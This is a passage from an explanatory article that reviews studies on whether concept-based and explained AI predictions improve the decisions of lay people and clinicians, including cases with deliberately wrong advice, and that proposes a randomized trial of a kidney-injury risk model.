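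For sparrows, both groups with concepts did significantly better than people with no support, whereas the group with only the label didn't. But neither concept group did significantly better than the label-only group, so the result doesn't show that the concepts made the difference. For emails, all three kinds of support helped by about the same amount.

The concepts did help with emails that the model got wrong. People who saw the concepts but could not correct them were right about these emails 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. Each person saw only two such emails, so this result rests on fewer than 200 judgments in each group.

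The sparrow results don't show the same protection. When the model was right, people who saw concepts answered correctly 90% of the time, compared with 85% for those who saw only the label and 74% for those with no support. When the model was wrong, the rounded averages imply that people were right about 69% of the time with no support, 55% with the label, 50% with concepts and 60% with correctable concepts. These last differences weren't significant, but they give no sign that people who saw concepts resisted the model's mistakes better than people with no support.

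### Who corrected the concepts

People mostly used correction as intended. With sparrows, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. With emails, where whether a message creates "time pressure" is more debatable, they changed 22% and 9%. When people corrected at least one concept, accuracy was higher for sparrows (88% against 79% with no corrections) but not for emails (82% against 83%).

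About a third of the people who could correct concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded them from the sparrow results, accuracy in that group rose from 83% to 86%, significantly higher than the label-only group's 79%. However, this compares the more active members of one group with everyone in the other. The label-only group presumably also included people who would never have corrected a concept, but the researchers could not identify and exclude them.

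The researchers doubt that this self-selection explains the whole result, because the same exclusion made no difference for emails. But extra effort may help more when people have to look closely at a bird than when they judge the tone of an email, so the email result doesn't rule out that explanation.

A fairer estimate keeps everyone in the comparison. The whole group with correctable concepts scored four points higher than the label-only group. If that difference came entirely from the 65% who made corrections, they gained about six points on average (4/0.65). The whole group scored one point higher than people who saw the concepts but couldn't change them, which works out to an average of between one and two points for those who made corrections. Most of any benefit could therefore have come from seeing the concepts. Neither difference was significant, and dividing by 0.65 doesn't make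 either more certain.

### From sparrows to patients

Concepts were unusually easy to correct in the sparrow task because the researchers chose photographs in which all six features were clearly visible. A person could check a concept by glancing at the photograph, but a doctor who wants to check "chronic kidney disease: yes" may have to search through years of notes and laboratory results.

The features also largely determine the species, so correcting them can often fix the model's answer. In contrast, BC-LLM's heart failure model predicted readmission only modestly better than guessing, and most of its errors probably occur in patients whose concept values are all correct. A doctor can't fix those errors by correcting a concept, because readmission depends on factors the model doesn't include.

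Clinicians also know much more about their patients than lay people know about sparrows. This could help them spot a wrong concept, but it leaves less for the model to add. A clinician may have dozens of other patients waiting, whereas the online participants had only the one task and could earn a £5 bonus for accuracy.

The best evidence from clinicians comes from melanoma diagnosis. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 skin images, first with only a program's diagnosis and then also with the features behind it, described in words and marked on the image. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of melanomas and the percentage of harmless moles they identified correctly, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. The increase was statistically significant, but it amounts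 to less than half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

The dermatologists all judged the same images twice and saw the explanations only the second time, so part of the gain could have come from looking again. The program is also only partly concept-based. Chanda and colleagues started from a concept bottleneck model but added an output layer trained partly on images without labeled features, so the program's diagnosis may not depend only on the features it lists. The dermatologists could read those features but not correct them.

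In a study of brain scans, adding an explanation to a program's prediction produced an even smaller gain in accuracy. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the program's prediction, and 88.5% when the program also highlighted the parts of the image that influenced it. Only the gain from the prediction was significant. This was one of just eight studies (15.7%) that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

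### When the advice is wrong

Readability matters most when the software is wrong and the clinician has a chance to notice, but accuracy averaged over all cases can hide how clinicians perform then. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, included only cases in which the software's advice was correct, so anything that made clinicians agree with it more also made them more accurate.

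In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) deliberately gave clinicians some bad advice from a model. Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read nine case descriptions and judged whether the patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. MDedge reports that 226 clinicians saw explanations with the model's predictions and 231 did not. Clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with an ordinary model and explanations than without any model.

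For some cases, Jabbour and colleagues used a model they had deliberately biased. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy then fell to 61.7%, 11.3 points lower than with no model. With explanations, it was still 9.1 points lower, and the researchers concluded that the explanations hadn't protected the clinicians. One bias made the model more likely to diagnose heart failure in overweight people. Its explanation highlighted body fat on the image, which should have been a warning.

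In a concept-based model, the same bias would have appeared in words, as a question about the patient's weight with a coefficient beside it. Clinicians may notice that more easily than a highlighted patch of tissue. But obesity is a familiar risk factor for heart failure, so a busy clinician might have found the question sensible and accepted the diagnosis.

Written explanations can make wrong advice more convincing. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, gave 257 Chinese medical students 15 cases each and asked them to divide 100 percentage points among five possible medicines. The students then saw a recommendation from the language model GPT-4o, which was right 73.4% of the time, and could revise their answers. Some also saw its reasoning. The table gives the average probability that students finally put on the correct medicine:

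| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Without an explanation | 87.4% | 14.3% |
| With an explanation | 93.7% | 9.4% |

Explanations therefore added 6.3 points when the advice was right and subtracted 4.9 when it was wrong. Because the advice was usually right, they added 3.3 points on average. If gains and losses matter equally, explanations like these help on average whenever the advice is right more than about 44% of the time (4.9/(6.3 + 4.9)).

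The average doesn't show how wrong advice affected students who had initially been right. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, an earlier version of the paper, Khanna, Wang and colleagues report that these students had put about 80% on the correct medicine before seeing the advice. They put 36% on it after wrong advice without an explanation, and 21% after wrong advice with one. Most of the drop therefore came from the advice, and the explanation made it larger.

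Some students saw probabilities for the top two medicines instead of a single recommendation, which gave them some protection against wrong advice. Without explanations, they put 18% on the correct medicine, compared with 10% for students who saw a single recommendation. Adding explanations lowered these figures to 12% and 7%. Showing uncertainty, as many clinicians request, may therefore help less if it comes with a confident argument.

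Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied 111 inexperienced medical students in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations didn't help significantly.

Experienced clinicians may be harder to mislead. In the 2026 skin-image experiment on whether explanations do more harm than good, lay people judged whether moles were cancerous, and primary care doctors listed possible skin diseases. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that wrong advice lowered lay people's accuracy by 14.6% on its own and by 21.1% with a language model's explanation. The doctors largely resisted wrong explanations. Their accuracy improved by 25.8% with the prediction alone and by 17.7% with a written explanation, though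 the difference between the two wasn't significant. The explanations made the doctors' confidence a better guide to whether they were right.

Unlike these explanations, a list of concepts contains no argument for a conclusion. If the model misreads a note, the mistake appears as a plain statement that the doctor can check against the chart. But if every answer is correct and the risk estimate is still wrong, a list of true facts could be as reassuring as a fluent paragraph. The apartment-price experiments give some reason to worry about this, because people who saw a model's weights often missed its errors.

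### More confidence, uncertain accuracy

Clinicians can also become more confident without clearly making better decisions. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested a program called AICare with 16 doctors, nurses and trainees in kidney medicine and obstetrics. AICare shows how a patient's predicted risk has changed over time, lists measurements such as albumin with importance weights, and adds a summary written by a language model, but it isn't a concept-based model. Each clinician assessed five patients with AICare and five with an ordinary display of the same records.

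The clinicians were significantly more confident with AICare and found the work less demanding. The researchers compared accuracy for only eight of them, all kidney staff who assessed patients' risk of dying within a year. Their accuracy rose from 62.5% to 72.5% (from 25 to 29 correct judgments out of 40). This increase could easily be due to chance. The five senior clinicians improved from 56% to 80%, while the three junior ones fell from 73% to 60%, but these groups are too small to show that experience explains the difference.

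The scoring was also harsh. Clinicians chose one of four risk ranges, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if it was above 50% for a patient who died or below 50% for one who survived. A clinician who rightly judged a patient's risk to be 40% would be marked wrong if the patient died. Such cases average out over thousands of patients, but they add a lot of noise when there are only 40 judgments.

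In AICare's recordings, senior clinicians inspected individual points on the risk curve about three times as often as junior ones and moved more often between the patient's history and current results. The senior clinicians averaged 132 seconds per patient with AICare and 114 without it, while the three junior clinicians with usable recordings averaged 75 seconds with it and 111 without. Neither difference in time was significant, but the pattern suggests that the same display can prompt some clinicians to check more and others to check less.

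### When concepts should help

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts are most useful when people find the task hard, can easily tell whether a concept is present, and are willing to interact with the model. This conclusion fits the rest of the evidence, though it needs some changes to apply to medicine.

For a concept-based model to improve decisions, the task has to be hard enough that clinicians are unsure of the answer, because they have little use for a model when they already know it. The concepts must also contain much of the information needed for the task, which the readmission concepts don't.

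A clinician should be able to check each concept independently of the model. PECARN's concepts are easy to check because the doctor who examines the child answers the questions. Most of HACHI's kidney questions are also fairly easy to check, because an anesthesiologist usually knows whether the operation is urgent or minimally invasive. A vague concept such as "complex medical history" would be much harder to check.

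Checking also takes time. If each of ten answers takes 20 seconds to find in the chart, checking them all takes more than three minutes. That is reasonable before a major operation or while planning a discharge, but not for a constantly updated sepsis score. For a sepsis alert, a nurse could check only the one or two answers that contribute most to it.

When clinicians see the explanation may matter too. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that people in the skin-image experiment deferred to the program more when they saw its explanation before making their own diagnosis. Like Hatherley and colleagues, the researchers suggest asking users for their own judgment first. With a concept-based model, clinicians could go further and answer each of the model's questions before seeing its answers, then review the disagreements. This would take longer,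 but it would draw attention to the answers most likely to be wrong.

### The missing trial

None of these studies randomly assigned clinicians to a concept-based risk model, the same model with its concepts hidden, or an opaque score with an explanation. HACHI's kidney model would be a good candidate for such a trial, because an anesthesiologist could check its ten answers before surgery and act on the risk, for instance by arranging extra creatinine tests afterwards. The trial would need five groups:

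| Group | What the anesthesiologist sees |
|---|---|
| Usual care | The patient's record, with no score |
| Risk only | The concept-based model's risk |
| Concepts | The same risk, with the ten answers and their weights |
| Correctable concepts | The same display, with answers the anesthesiologist can change |
| Explained opaque score | The risk from the most accurate opaque score available, with SHAP values |

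The risk-only group is essential because its members would get the same predictions as the group that sees the concepts. Any difference between the two groups' decisions would therefore come from the display, not the model's accuracy. Comparing correctable concepts with the explained opaque score would address the choice a hospital faces.

The trial could start by having each anesthesiologist choose plans for 20 past patients. A panel of specialists who had read the full charts would judge whether each plan was sound, which is fairer than scoring a plan by whether the patient happened to develop a kidney injury. Some cases should contain a misread note, and others should have correct answers but a misleading risk estimate, with enough of each kind to report accuracy separately. The researchers should also record how long each decision took, how confident the anesthesiologist was, and whether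 each correction agreed with the chart. The main analysis should include anesthesiologists who never correct anything.

A study would need about 1,500 independent judgments per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 79% to 83%, the gap between label-only support and correctable concepts in the sparrow task. Judgments by the same person aren't independent, so if each anesthesiologist judged 20 cases, a realistic number might be 150 anesthesiologists per group, whereas Furby and colleagues had 12 clinicians in total.

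A second stage would use the model in real operations and count kidney injuries, extra tests and complications. It should randomize whole hospitals or surgical teams, because an anesthesiologist who has learned the ten questions would still remember them when treating patients in the comparison group. If 8% of patients normally develop the injury, showing that a score reduces this to 6% would take at least 2,500 patients per group, and more after accounting for similarities among patients treated by the same team. Detecting a difference between 7.5% with one display and 8% with another would take about 45,000 per group. A trial of patients' outcomes could establish whether a score is worth using at all, but the choice between readable and opaque displays will probably have to be based on how well clinicians decide with each.
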